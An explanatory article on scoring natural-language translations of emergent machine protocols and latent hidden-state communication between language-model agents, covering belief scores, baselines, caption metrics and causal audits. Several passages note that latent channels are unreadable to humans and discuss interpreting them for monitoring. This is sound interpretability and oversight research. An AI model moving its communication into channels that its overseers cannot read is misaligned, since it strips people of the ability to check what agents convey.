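# How to score translations of machine-invented protocols into natural language

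## What a translation of a machine protocol is, and what can be scored

A machine protocol is a code that artificial agents developed in training and that no human designed. Researchers call the study of such codes emergent communication or emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications on the subject. The messages may be strings of arbitrary symbols or long lists of numbers, and a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them. A translator is any procedure that turns such a message into natural-language text. The text can be fluent and still be wrong, and errors are harder to detect than in translations of human languages because of how the protocols develop.

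### How a protocol arises

The usual setting is a referential game, a descendant of the signaling game described by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses a version with two small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. The game draws two photographs from a collection covering 463 everyday concepts (cat, apple, car) and makes one of them the target. The speaker receives both images, with the target identified, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener receives the symbol and the same two images in random order, and picks one. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise.

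That payoff is the only training signal. The symbols start out meaningless, and they acquire any meaning they have because some ways of using them win more often than others. After 50,000 training iterations, the pairs won 99 to 100% of their games.

The reward doesn't favor a code that resembles human language, or even a rich one. One speaker design used up to 58 of its 100 symbols, while another used only two and still won 99% of the time, because one bit is enough to identify one of two pictures. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) used a harder game, with nine distractors beside the target and messages of six symbols from an alphabet of 64, which allows about 69 billion different messages. The listeners found the right image 70 to 80% of the time, depending on how closely the distractors resembled the target.

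Agents that already have a human language keep to it unless they are under pressure to change. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o play the game in plain English with pictures of flags. When each description was limited to one word, 46% of the words it used were invented, such as "blorple", but none were when the limit was two words. *GlossoGen* (2026) likewise reports that language-model agents change their language only under pressure to communicate more effectively.

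### What the messages are made of

A discrete protocol, like the two above, consists of symbols from a fixed list, so an evaluator can count the symbols and tabulate which one goes with which picture.

Continuous protocols do not allow this. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies deep communicating policies, its term for networks that act and also send each other messages, each a vector of 64 real numbers. In one task, two simulated cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The vectors might encode coordinates, or just the times of entering and leaving the intersection, and you can't tell which by looking at the numbers. The same vector hardly ever occurs twice, so if a score depends on the probability of a message in a given situation, that probability has to come from a fitted model rather than a count.

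More recently, agents built on large language models have begun to send each other their internal states instead of text, which is called latent communication. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen representative works available by mid-July 2026 and sorts most of them by what the sender transmits: embeddings (the vectors that stand for input tokens), hidden states (the vectors that pass from one layer of the model to the next), or key-value caches (the stored intermediate results with which a model attends to earlier text). *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a method that sends hidden states. One model writes a plan. Interlat collects the last-layer hidden state from just before each token of the plan, runs the sequence through a small trained adapter, and inserts the result into the second model's input where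 the text would have gone. On household tasks in a simulated environment, the receiving model succeeded in 70.5% of cases with hidden states and 64.3% with the written plan. On a mathematics benchmark, however, a model trained on the full text plans did better overall. A compressed version of Interlat also cut communication latency by a factor of up to 24. Liu notes that humans cannot read what agents send each other this way.

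### Why nobody can simply check the translation

Machine protocols have no bilingual speakers and no natural parallel text, so an editor can't check a translation the way they would check one from French. Putting a person and an agent in the same situation and pairing their messages doesn't create parallel text either, because, as Andreas and colleagues point out, the two messages may serve different functions. For example, the person might mention the color while the agent signals something about position. Levy and colleagues instead use captions of the target images, written by people who never played the game.

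A phrasebook made for one protocol also can't be reused for another. Levy and colleagues trained several pairs of agents from different random starting points and translated each pair's messages about the same test images. Translation quality on one protocol did not correlate with quality on another, and they conclude that each training run produces its own protocol.

In the basic version of Interlat, a latent communication method, each hidden state comes with the token that the model wrote next. These tokens form a written plan, which is one candidate translation of the hidden states but can't serve as the standard for judging others. The reason for sending hidden states is that they hold information the written tokens leave out, such as the alternatives and how probable each was. Interlat's compressed version generates its messages without writing any text, so it lacks even this candidate.

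The worst difficulty is that the agents may describe the world by features that people have no names for. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the two-picture game and compared how speaker and listener represent the images internally. In successful pairs, the two agents' similarity judgments correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with similarities between the input image features. The speaker represented two photographs of avocados with similar input features as dissimilar, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. When given pairs of pure random noise, agents from the original game still won 95% of the time, and agents from a variant designed to encourage concepts won 87%, where guessing gives 50%.

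The two-symbol speaker's success rate supports the same conclusion. Lazaridou and colleagues found that its symbols divided the objects, noisily, into living and non-living things. Two random objects fall on the same side of any two-way division at least about half the time, and the listener then has to guess. A speaker whose symbols indicated only a fixed property of the target could therefore win at most about 75% of games. This speaker won 99%, so its symbols must depend in some way on a comparison of the two pictures, and "a living thing" is a poor translation of either symbol, even if it often fits the target.

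### Beliefs and bits

A translation of a message that has no dictionary entry can still preserve what the message conveys about what the speaker observed. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) starts from the observation that a discrete channel forces many inputs to share one message. The meaning of a message is therefore best written as a probability distribution over states, where a state is whatever the speaker might be observing.

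Take a speaker that sees a red card or a blue card, equally often. It sends symbol 7 for 90% of the red cards and 10% of the blue ones, and symbol 4 otherwise. A listener familiar with these habits, on receiving a 7, should believe "red" with probability 0.9 and "blue" with probability 0.1. Suppose the translator renders 7 as "reddish, perhaps", and an English reader comes away with 0.6 and 0.4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the second belief Q is from the first belief P:

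KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all states x.

Here that comes to 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.23 nats. Other readings of the same symbol compare as follows.

| Reader's belief (red, blue) | KL from the belief (0.9, 0.1), in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.53 |
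| 0.1, 0.9 | 2.54 |
| 1, 0 | infinite |

In the last row, the text makes the reader certain of red, which rules out a state the message had left open. A single such case makes the average over a whole test set infinite, so evaluators who use the measure have to keep every probability above zero. Swapping P and Q also changes the result, from 0.33 to 0.45 in the worked example.

KL divergence compares two beliefs after one message, while mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state from seeing a message, taken over the whole code. Before any symbol arrives, the color of the card is uncertain by 1 bit. After a 7 or a 4, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the messages carry 0.53 bits about the color. The table's third row also shows 0.53 because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the belief after a message and the belief before it. For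 scale, picking one image out of ten without error takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

Liu estimates that one text token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. That capacity is how much the vector could hold if every digit meant something. It is different from mutual information, which is how much someone could learn about the sender's situation from the vector, and which is mostly unmeasured.

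### Five scores

A reference score measures how closely a translation agrees with reference descriptions, such as image captions, that people wrote for the same situations. It may count shared words or estimate similarity of meaning. It is easy to compute, but it compares the translation with what a person would say about the situation, which may differ from what the message conveyed.

The belief score measures how far the listener's belief after reading the translation is from the native listener's belief after receiving the original message. The native listener is the one trained with the speaker. The distance is usually a KL divergence. *Translating Neuralese* chooses its translations by this criterion. Beliefs can't be observed directly, so both must be estimated with a model or a guessing task.

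In an interchange test, the evaluator replaces the original messages in the cooperative task with their translations and measures the outcome, such as games won or collisions avoided. The listener can be a person or a program fitted to human data (a model human). The score depends on how the result compares with the native listener's.

A round-trip test uses a second procedure, a back-translator, to turn the text back into a protocol message, and scores how closely that message matches the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason for such a test, which is that nobody knows what a model's internal state encodes, so nobody can check an explanation of it directly. The paper trains the translator and back-translator together, which could in principle produce wordings that only those two can use.

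Information loss is the mutual information between state and message minus the mutual information between state and translation. It measures how much of the message's information about the state no reader can recover from the translation. It doesn't measure how actual readers understand the words. If a translator writes "blue" for every 7 and "red" for every 4, the loss is zero, because anyone who learns of the swap can undo it. An ordinary reader, who doesn't know of the swap, is 2.54 bits off, as the fourth row of the table shows. The gap between what a text statistically indicates and what a reader takes it to mean is called misreading.

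### Good translations of bad messages

When the speaker sends symbol 7, the card is red nine times in ten and blue otherwise. A perfect translation of 7 is "probably red", and a person who bets on red after reading it loses one time in ten. Translating better can't reduce that loss, because the error is in the message. A program that saw the card and wrote "blue" whenever the speaker sent 7 for a blue card would win every bet and match every caption, but it would be describing the card instead of translating the symbol. The quality of a translation is therefore separate from the quality of the protocol.

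Published scores mix the quality of a protocol with the quality of its translation. In two of the games of Levy and colleagues, the agents played about equally well (80.2% and 78.4% correct, with standard errors above two points), but the translations scored 6.85 and 9.21 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the captions. Better play therefore does not explain the higher translation score. A protocol can also work better than human language. On the flag pictures, Carmeli and colleagues got 89% accuracy from a concise code that GPT-4o invented and 79% from its plain English, with about ten characters per description. Andreas and colleagues found that a listener built for human descriptions of colors did slightly better with translated machine messages. They attribute the gain to the agents' strategy, which the translation preserved.

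Lazaridou and colleagues also tested a speaker that they had trained partly to name objects, so that each of its symbols came with an English word. They showed people 298 pairs of images, each with the word for the symbol that the speaker had sent, and people chose the right image in 68% of cases. All 298 pairs came from games that the native listener had won, so the protocol caused none of the errors. If the agents had succeeded in only 70% of cases, a score of 68% would have been close to the best a faithful translation could do.

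## Before scoring: what the messages carry, and which baselines to fix

A translator produces text for any message, even one that carries no information or one that the listener ignores. Before scoring any text, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the messages carry information and whether the listener uses it. In a referential game, winning shows both, because the players can't do much better than chance without a working code. In richer environments, agents can earn reward without communicating. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the first question to ask in these environments is whether the agents use their language.

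### Signaling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) splits this question in two. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than a message of all zeros would. The degree matters, because most agents with a channel will meet both definitions to some extent.

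An experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows agents signaling almost without listening to each other. Two agents exchange symbols and then each choose an action. Their rewards depend on a payoff table that both can see and that changes every round. In the smallest version, with two actions and four symbols, an agent's message carried 0.20 nats of information about its own next action, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely actions. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The messages the agents sent still carried 0.20 nats, and the rewards were practically the same (1.42 and 1.43). The other agent never saw the original messages, so the information in them can't be explained by its usefulness to that agent.

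This happened because one network computed both the action and the message. Its inner layers sorted the situations by which action to take, and the message reflected that sorting. When the researchers left the message layer untrained, the figure was still 0.17 nats, but it fell to 0.03 when they used separate networks for acting and messaging. In the normally trained pairs, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of games, and in 99.9% of games with eight actions. Each agent could already predict the other's move from the payoff table about as well as it could with the message.

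A translator could render such a symbol as "about to play the first action" and be right more often than chance. That translation is useful to someone who wants to monitor the speaker, but it doesn't explain how the agents coordinate. An interchange test would be worthless here because a listener that ignores the original messages does equally well with any translation of them.

Listening without signaling is also possible. For example, a roadside speaker might send 7 or 4 at random to two cars that have learned that the northbound car goes first after a 7. The symbol prevents collisions but carries no information about what the speaker observed. The right translation of 7 is therefore the rule "northbound goes first", and a translation that describes the traffic would add information that isn't in the message. Lowe and colleagues considered whether their agents were using messages as this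 kind of random public signal and ruled it out.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes that positive listening is a relatively weak demand. Peters and colleagues weaken it further by counting a listener that processes a message and then disregards it. The stricter reading is more useful for scoring translations, because the belief score and the interchange test both need a measurable effect.

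### Does it matter which message arrives?

To test whether a listener uses a message, it is better to replace the message with a genuine one about something else than to remove it and see whether the listener does worse. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on removal. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they saw in training, and a row of zeros in place of the message may be such an input, so the listener can do worse even if the messages never contained anything useful.

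Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, built an audit on this idea. They applied it to LatentMAS, a method in which one language model passes its key-value cache to another, which then gives the final answer. The receiving model and its question stay fixed while the message varies between four settings:

- no message;
- an other-example message, which the sender produced for a different question of the same test set, with roughly the same length;
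- a self-generated message, which the receiver produces about the current question with the same amount of computation;
- the current-example message, which is the original.

They define five measures.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signaling | the current-example message with a fact about the sender, here whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | the receiver's predictions with the current-example message and with none |
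| Causal influence of communication | the receiver's predictions with the current-example and the other-example message |
| Content-attributable gain | accuracy with the current-example message minus accuracy with the other-example message |
| Self-substitution gap | accuracy with the current-example message minus accuracy with the self-generated message |

The overall effect of the channel is the accuracy with the original message minus the accuracy with none. It splits exactly into two parts:

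A(current) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(current) − A(other)]

The first bracket is what any message from the sender does, whatever question it was about. The second is the content-attributable gain.

With Qwen3-4B, an open model of four billion parameters, a message about another problem lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by 6.17 percentage points, and the right content added 5.17. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Because these effects nearly cancel, the overall effect was −1.00 points, and by the usual standard the channel would appear to do nothing. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the channel raised the same model's accuracy by 15.00 points. A message from another problem raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 were due to content, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the overall effect was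 −0.63 points, with −2.97 from a message about another problem and +2.34 from content.

The pattern doesn't hold for the larger Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, the parts changed sign (+3.96 and −2.29). On MATH-500, content accounted for 1.88 of 10.00 points, with an interval that includes zero. The samples are also small. For the 4B model, Zhang and Emu used 100 GSM8K problems with three runs each and 60 MATH-500 problems with one run each.

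The split changes what counts as a failed translation. On MATH-500, a translation could convey everything the message held about the problem and still lose the 8.33 points that come from having some message in the cache. That loss would not be the translator's fault. On GSM8K, a good translation might do better than the original message if it kept the content and dropped whatever did the harm. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a message contains anything to translate.

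On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the sender's message than with one it had generated itself, though the interval includes zero. The sender's message had useful content, but perhaps nothing that the receiver couldn't have worked out from the question. On MATH-500, the sender's message did 6.67 points better than the self-generated one, but that interval also includes zero.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), a larger audit of LatentMAS, found smaller content effects, using 500 questions and five runs per setting. On GSM8K, the right message beat a mismatched one by 1.52 points for Qwen3-4B, but the audit detected no advantage for the 8B and 14B models. The GSM8K questions came from the training split, which the models may have memorized, and a message can't help a model that has already memorized the answer. Both audits found an effect in the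 same direction for the 4B model, but its size remains uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues also show that an empty message can be a misleading baseline. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, while a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4. When the cache was replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, the model got none of 2,500 answers right. An evaluator who had tried only zeros or noise would have concluded that the messages carried a lot of content.

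Message content had a large effect when the sender knew something the receiver needed. In one task, the sender saw four newly invented names, each paired with an invented signal word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the real message and 23 to 25% correctly with a message about irrelevant pairs, where guessing gives 25%. With a mismatched message, taken from another example, about 64% of its answers were correct for that example's list. An evaluator who can choose the task should give the sender private information the receiver needs, so that the message carries content a translation can get right or wrong.

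*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) found that message content affected accuracy on ordinary science questions too. Its agents are diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text, and each agent held one of the two facts needed to answer a question. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones, and 46.8% with messages from questions that had a different answer. The content effect, measured as the gap between right and wrong messages, was therefore 34.0 points, although the channel's overall gain was only 8.2. Wrong messages lowered accuracy well below the no-message level, presumably because the receiver relied on them.

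### Content that captions do not describe

Even where the content matters, it need not be anything a person would mention. Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise games, from 2018, are an early and extreme case. In their two-picture game, a pretrained vision network converts each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents receive instead of pixels. For the noise games, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these lists with numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. The agents still won most of the time, even though these inputs contained no objects or scenes.

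The speaker was comparing the two inputs. When Bouchacourt and Baroni presented 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and switched which input in each pair was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs.

They also tested a milder explanation, that the agents might have merged all dogs into one concept because the game never requires them to tell one dog from another. In that case, photographs of the same concept should be more alike in the speaker's representation than in the input. Instead, their average similarity on a standardized scale fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker. This is better evidence than the noise games that the agents ignore concepts when they have photographs. The noise games show only that the agents can win without concepts. In the variant designed to encourage concepts, where speaker and listener saw different photographs of the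 same concept, the drop was smaller (to 1.07), and similarity within broad classes such as mammals or furniture rose a little, from 0.61 to 0.75.

A caption can thus describe the target correctly and have nothing to do with the message. If a translator renders a symbol from this game as "a dog on a lawn", the dog probably comes from the captions the translator was trained on. An evaluator can check for this by giving the translator messages that the speaker sent about noise images. If the translations of those messages also mention dogs and lawns, the evaluator has little reason to trust the translator's captions for real photographs.

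### The context-only translator

The same problem has appeared in research on activation verbalization, where the translators are much more capable. There, a second language model, the verbalizer, describes the internal activations of a target model in words. No agents are communicating, but the translator's task is similar because the messages that models send each other in Interlat are also hidden states.

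Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers reveal anything that one couldn't get from the target model's input text. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer without further training. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. The questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the text and the question but no activations.

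| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

LIT did better than the control on some kinds of fact, such as an athlete's sport with Llama (84% against 76%), but on average neither method beat it. So a high score on this test is not evidence that the verbalizer learned anything from the activations that wasn't already in the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary model, which got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for LIT. A verbalizer could likewise be recovering the text internally and then answering from general knowledge.

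Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people and training only the target model on their biographies. When a person's attributes matched what the name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and the verbalizer's answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. With wholly fictional names and attributes, both methods scored zero, although the target model had learned the facts. In the reverse test, the verbalizer knew the fictional people and the target model didn't. LIT still named the right attribute 12 to 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a faithful verbalizer would have found no facts about these people in the target model to report.

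These experiments used models of about eight billion parameters. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that explanations from newer verbalizers can still contain plausible details that the activation doesn't support, and lists the language patterns the verbalizer has learned among the possible causes.

A translator of machine messages can likewise draw on the message, on the context (the task, the pictures on offer, any text it sees), and on what it learned in training. Only what it takes from the message is translation, and the finished text doesn't show where its content came from. The evaluator therefore has to train a second translator with the same model, training texts and context, but without messages. The difference between the two translators' scores is what the message contributed. Blanking the message in the finished translator won't work instead, for the reason Lowe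 and colleagues give about zeros.

In terms of information, with X for the state, M for the message and C for the context:

I(X; M, C) = I(X; C) + I(X; M | C)

The context-only translator can capture everything in the term I(X; C). Translating the message can add only the last term, the information that the message provides to someone who already knows the context.

The speaker's symbol, 7 for red or 4 for blue, still fits the card nine times in ten, but now 80% of the cards are red. A context-only translator that knows the deck writes "red" every time and is right in 80% of rounds. A translator that reads the symbols writes "red" for 7 and "blue" for 4, and is right in 90%. Compared with a coin toss, the second translator appears to gain 40 points from the messages, but knowing the deck accounts for 30 of them. The messages add 0.36 bits of information about the card's color, down from 0.53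 when the colors were equally common.

An evaluator can also test directly whether a translator reads the message, by keeping the context fixed and changing only the message. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes such a test, using three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. All three copies processed the same text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. A translator that used only the context would have had no basis for telling the copies apart.

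### The baselines

Any score needs five points of comparison. The last column of the table gives the share of correct colors in the card game with 80% red cards.

| Baseline | What a translation rules out by beating it | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Random translation: a sentence drawn at random from the translator's kind of text | The score rewards any fluent text on the subject | 50% |
| Translated messages of untrained agents | The translator, or the structure of the agents' networks, produces the score without a learned protocol | 50%, if the symbols are unrelated to the card |
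| Translation of another message from the same protocol | The score comes from the protocol's general style and subject | 64% |
| Context-only translator | The score comes from context and prior knowledge | 80% |
| Native listener | Nothing: it is the ceiling | 90% |

The translation of another message gets 64% because it keeps the right proportion of "red" and "blue" but attaches them to the wrong rounds. It is easier to beat than the context-only translator, and it can score lower than giving no message, as it did on Gazzaev and colleagues' science questions. Beating it proves that the match between message and situation affects the score, but not that the translation helps a reader.

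Even untrained agents' messages can carry information. In Lowe and colleagues' experiment, an untrained message layer signaled nearly as much as a trained one. Levy and colleagues report that random agents picked the right image out of ten in 13.55% of games (standard error 1.23), compared with 10% for guessing. Translations of the random agents' messages scored 0.07 on BLEU, against 6 to 9 for trained agents. A translation's gain over this baseline is due to training, and may reflect less than all the information the messages carry.

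If readers of a translation name the right color in 85% of rounds, they score 35 points above readers of a random translation. It is fairer to say that their score is only halfway from the context-only translator's to the native listener's.

The native listener sets an approximate ceiling for outcomes and beliefs, but not for agreement with captions, because it produces no text. A translation could exceed this ceiling, since a trained listener may use its messages imperfectly and a careful reader could get more out of them. If one does, the evaluator should first check whether the translator had access to something the listener did not.

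## Scoring against reference descriptions

The easiest way to score a translation is to compare it with human-written captions of the same image. The evaluator shows the trained speaker a set of captioned images and records its message about each one. The translator turns each message into a sentence, and a program measures how closely the sentence matches the image's captions. The caption writers never saw the message, so the evaluator still has to find out how much of a high score is due to the message.

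Most of the studies below use MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with five captions each. Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) paid online workers to write the captions. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and write at least eight words. These instructions also determine what a translation can get credit for.

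### What the metrics compute

BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a caption:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the caption, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighboring words, and so on up to sequences of four words. A sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the caption. The factor b is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the caption, in which case it is e^(1 − caption length / translation length).

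BLEU can score a wrong translation far above a correct one. In an example from Levy and colleagues, the caption is "A woman on a court with a tennis racket", and their system translated the speaker's message as "A man on a court with a tennis racket". Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight pairs of adjacent words, five of the seven triples and four of the six sequences of four. The BLEU score is the fourth root of 8/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, which is 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A correct sentence such as "a tennis player holding her racket" shares three words and one pair with the caption but no triple, so its BLEU is zero. Evaluators avoid such zeros by pooling the counts over a whole test set or by smoothing them, but the wrong sentence still scores far higher.

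Pooling references doesn't make BLEU much more sensitive to a wrong word. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) scored one human caption per COCO image against the other four. When they replaced every "woman" with "man", BLEU fell from 19.96 to 19.63.

The other common metrics are more tolerant of rewording:

- METEOR pairs up the words of the two sentences, accepting synonyms and different endings. It combines the share of the translation's words that found a partner with the share of the caption's words that did, and deducts something if the matches are scattered.
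- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the tennis example the wrong sentence scores 0.89 and the correct one 0.39.
- BERTScore uses a language model to convert each word, in its context, into a vector. It matches every word with the most similar word in the other sentence and averages the similarities.
- The CLIP score uses no captions. CLIP is a pair of networks that convert images and texts into vectors of the same kind, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the translation's vector and the image's. According to *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025), it agrees better with human judgments of captions than word overlap does. It still compares the text with the picture, though, and the message plays no part in it.

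### Five captions instead of one

Levy and colleagues score each translation against all five captions of its image and keep the highest score. They do this because annotators notice different things and write differently, so a good translation needs to resemble only one of the captions.

Accepting a match with any of five captions raises every score, including those of bad translations. If an unrelated sentence had a one in ten chance of resembling each caption, and those chances were independent, it would resemble at least one caption 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Captions of the same picture are similar to each other, so the real increase is smaller, but comparison with a baseline is fair only if the baseline is scored against the same five captions.

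Chen and colleagues pool the captions instead, so a translation can match phrases from different captions. In their tests, human captions got a BLEU of 0.217 (21.7 on the 100-point scale) against five references and 0.471 against forty. A BLEU score therefore means little without the number of captions and how they were combined.

The practical ceiling for BLEU is also far below 100. When Caglayan and colleagues scored each human caption against the other four for the same image, the average was 19.5, while an automatic captioning system got 30.3 on the same test. The human captions were correct, but the system's captions kept closer to the most common phrases.

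### Translating without paired examples

Levy and colleagues trained agents on four versions of the referential game, which differ in where the nine distractors come from. In the Random game, they come from the whole dataset. In the Inter-category game, each comes from a different category, and none from the target's. In the Supercategory game, they come from the target's broad class, so a giraffe may appear next to a cow. In the Category game, they come from the target's own category, so a giraffe appears among other giraffes.

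Their translator starts from a pretrained language model, which they fine-tune on the recorded messages and on MS COCO captions without indicating which caption belongs to which message. They train it to restore sentences and messages after dropping or shuffling some of the words, and to translate a message into English and back until it recovers the original. Without paired examples, the translator has to rely on patterns that the two collections share, such as which expressions are frequent and which occur together.

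| | Category | Supercategory | Random | Inter-category | Untrained agents | Chinese captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 7.41 | 6.08 | 6.85 | 9.21 | 0.071 | 5.65 |
| METEOR | 0.295 | 0.276 | 0.289 | 0.310 | 0.115 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 | 0.343 | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.173 | 0.356 |
| BERTScore | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.543 | 0.74 |
| CLIP score | 0.180 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.151 | not reported |

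The Inter-category protocol scored best on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Levy and colleagues suspect that having to tell different categories apart leads agents to signal things people have words for. BERTScore is nearly the same for all four games, and the differences in METEOR are well within the standard errors.

All four protocols score far above the untrained agents, but much of that gap could come from caption-like wording instead of a match with the right picture. Caglayan and colleagues searched the COCO training captions for the one that scored best when used for every test image. They found "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", which got a BLEU of 9.1 and a ROUGE-L of 0.348. The BLEU score comes from pooled captions and can't be compared with those in the table. The ROUGE-L score is about the same as for the trained protocols and twice as high as for the untrained agents, so the translations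 of the untrained agents' messages probably don't even read like captions.

This comparison is rough because the two papers used different software. Levy and colleagues' METEOR scores are higher than the 0.242 that Caglayan and colleagues report for human captions, but that doesn't show that the translations are better than human captions. A direct answer would need the baseline score for translations from other messages, computed with the same code, but Levy and colleagues don't report it.

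The gains in CLIP score are more modest. Untrained agents scored 0.151, the best protocol 0.191, and real captions 0.29, so the best protocol closes a little over a quarter of the gap between untrained agents and real captions. With standard errors of about 0.02, the lowest-scoring protocol is not clearly above the untrained agents.

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L correlated strongly with each other (0.72) but only weakly with the CLIP score (0.26). Levy and colleagues attribute this to the captions, since people can describe one image in many ways. Because the three overlap metrics compare the same words with the same captions, their agreement should count as one piece of evidence.

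### What the Chinese comparison calibrates

For the last column of the table, Levy and colleagues trained the same system on about 30,000 Chinese captions in place of the messages and translated them into English. The BLEU score was 5.65, lower than for any of the machine protocols.

The translation system scores below 6 on Chinese captions, even though they have a meaning and people wrote them about the same kind of picture. A score of 6 to 9 therefore doesn't show that a protocol is meaningless or especially hard to translate. Levy and colleagues point out that they had relatively few Chinese captions, which may explain why the machine messages scored higher.

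Scoring against reference descriptions doesn't show that the translations of machine messages are as accurate as the translations from Chinese, which anyone who reads Chinese can check directly. In one published example, a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The system correctly identified large animals outdoors but picked the wrong species. If it translated a machine message about the same picture this way, an evaluator could see that elephants don't fit the picture, but not whether the message had distinguished zebras from elephants. The translator might have mistaken the species, or the message might not have specified one.

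The same difficulty applies to details that a translation adds. One of Levy and colleagues' translations ends with "and a mouse", although no mouse is visible in the picture. They suspect that the translator had learned to write captions of a certain length and added the phrase to reach it. They suggest testing faithfulness by translating the text back and giving the result to the listener.

### Translating with paired examples

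An earlier study, *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022), trained a translator on pairs of messages and captions to rate the protocols. Each pair consisted of the speaker's message for one of 50,000 COCO images and that image's caption, which the translator learned to produce from the message. Yao and colleagues reasoned that the closer a protocol is to human language, the faster a translator should learn it, so they stopped training after two passes through the data and measured ROUGE-L.

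They compared this score with a practical test of each protocol. They trained a language model on the protocol's messages, then on a small amount of Romanian or Hebrew text, and measured how well it predicted that language. The 200 protocols were snapshots from 20 training runs with different vocabulary sizes and message lengths.

| Score of the protocol | Correlation with results on Romanian | On Hebrew |
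|---|---|---|
| Translation score (ROUGE-L) | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| Game accuracy | 0.672 | 0.737 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Researchers had often used topographic similarity, which measures whether similar inputs get similar messages, to judge how language-like a protocol is, but here it predicted almost nothing. The translation score did better than game accuracy, though some of its success may come from snapshots taken very early in training, which had low scores and poor results. The translation score also ranked some settings wrongly. Protocols with a vocabulary limit of 4,035 symbols scored higher than those with a limit of 10,000 but were less useful for training the language model.

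These correlations support using the translation score to predict how useful a protocol is for training language models. The study didn't test whether individual translations were correct.

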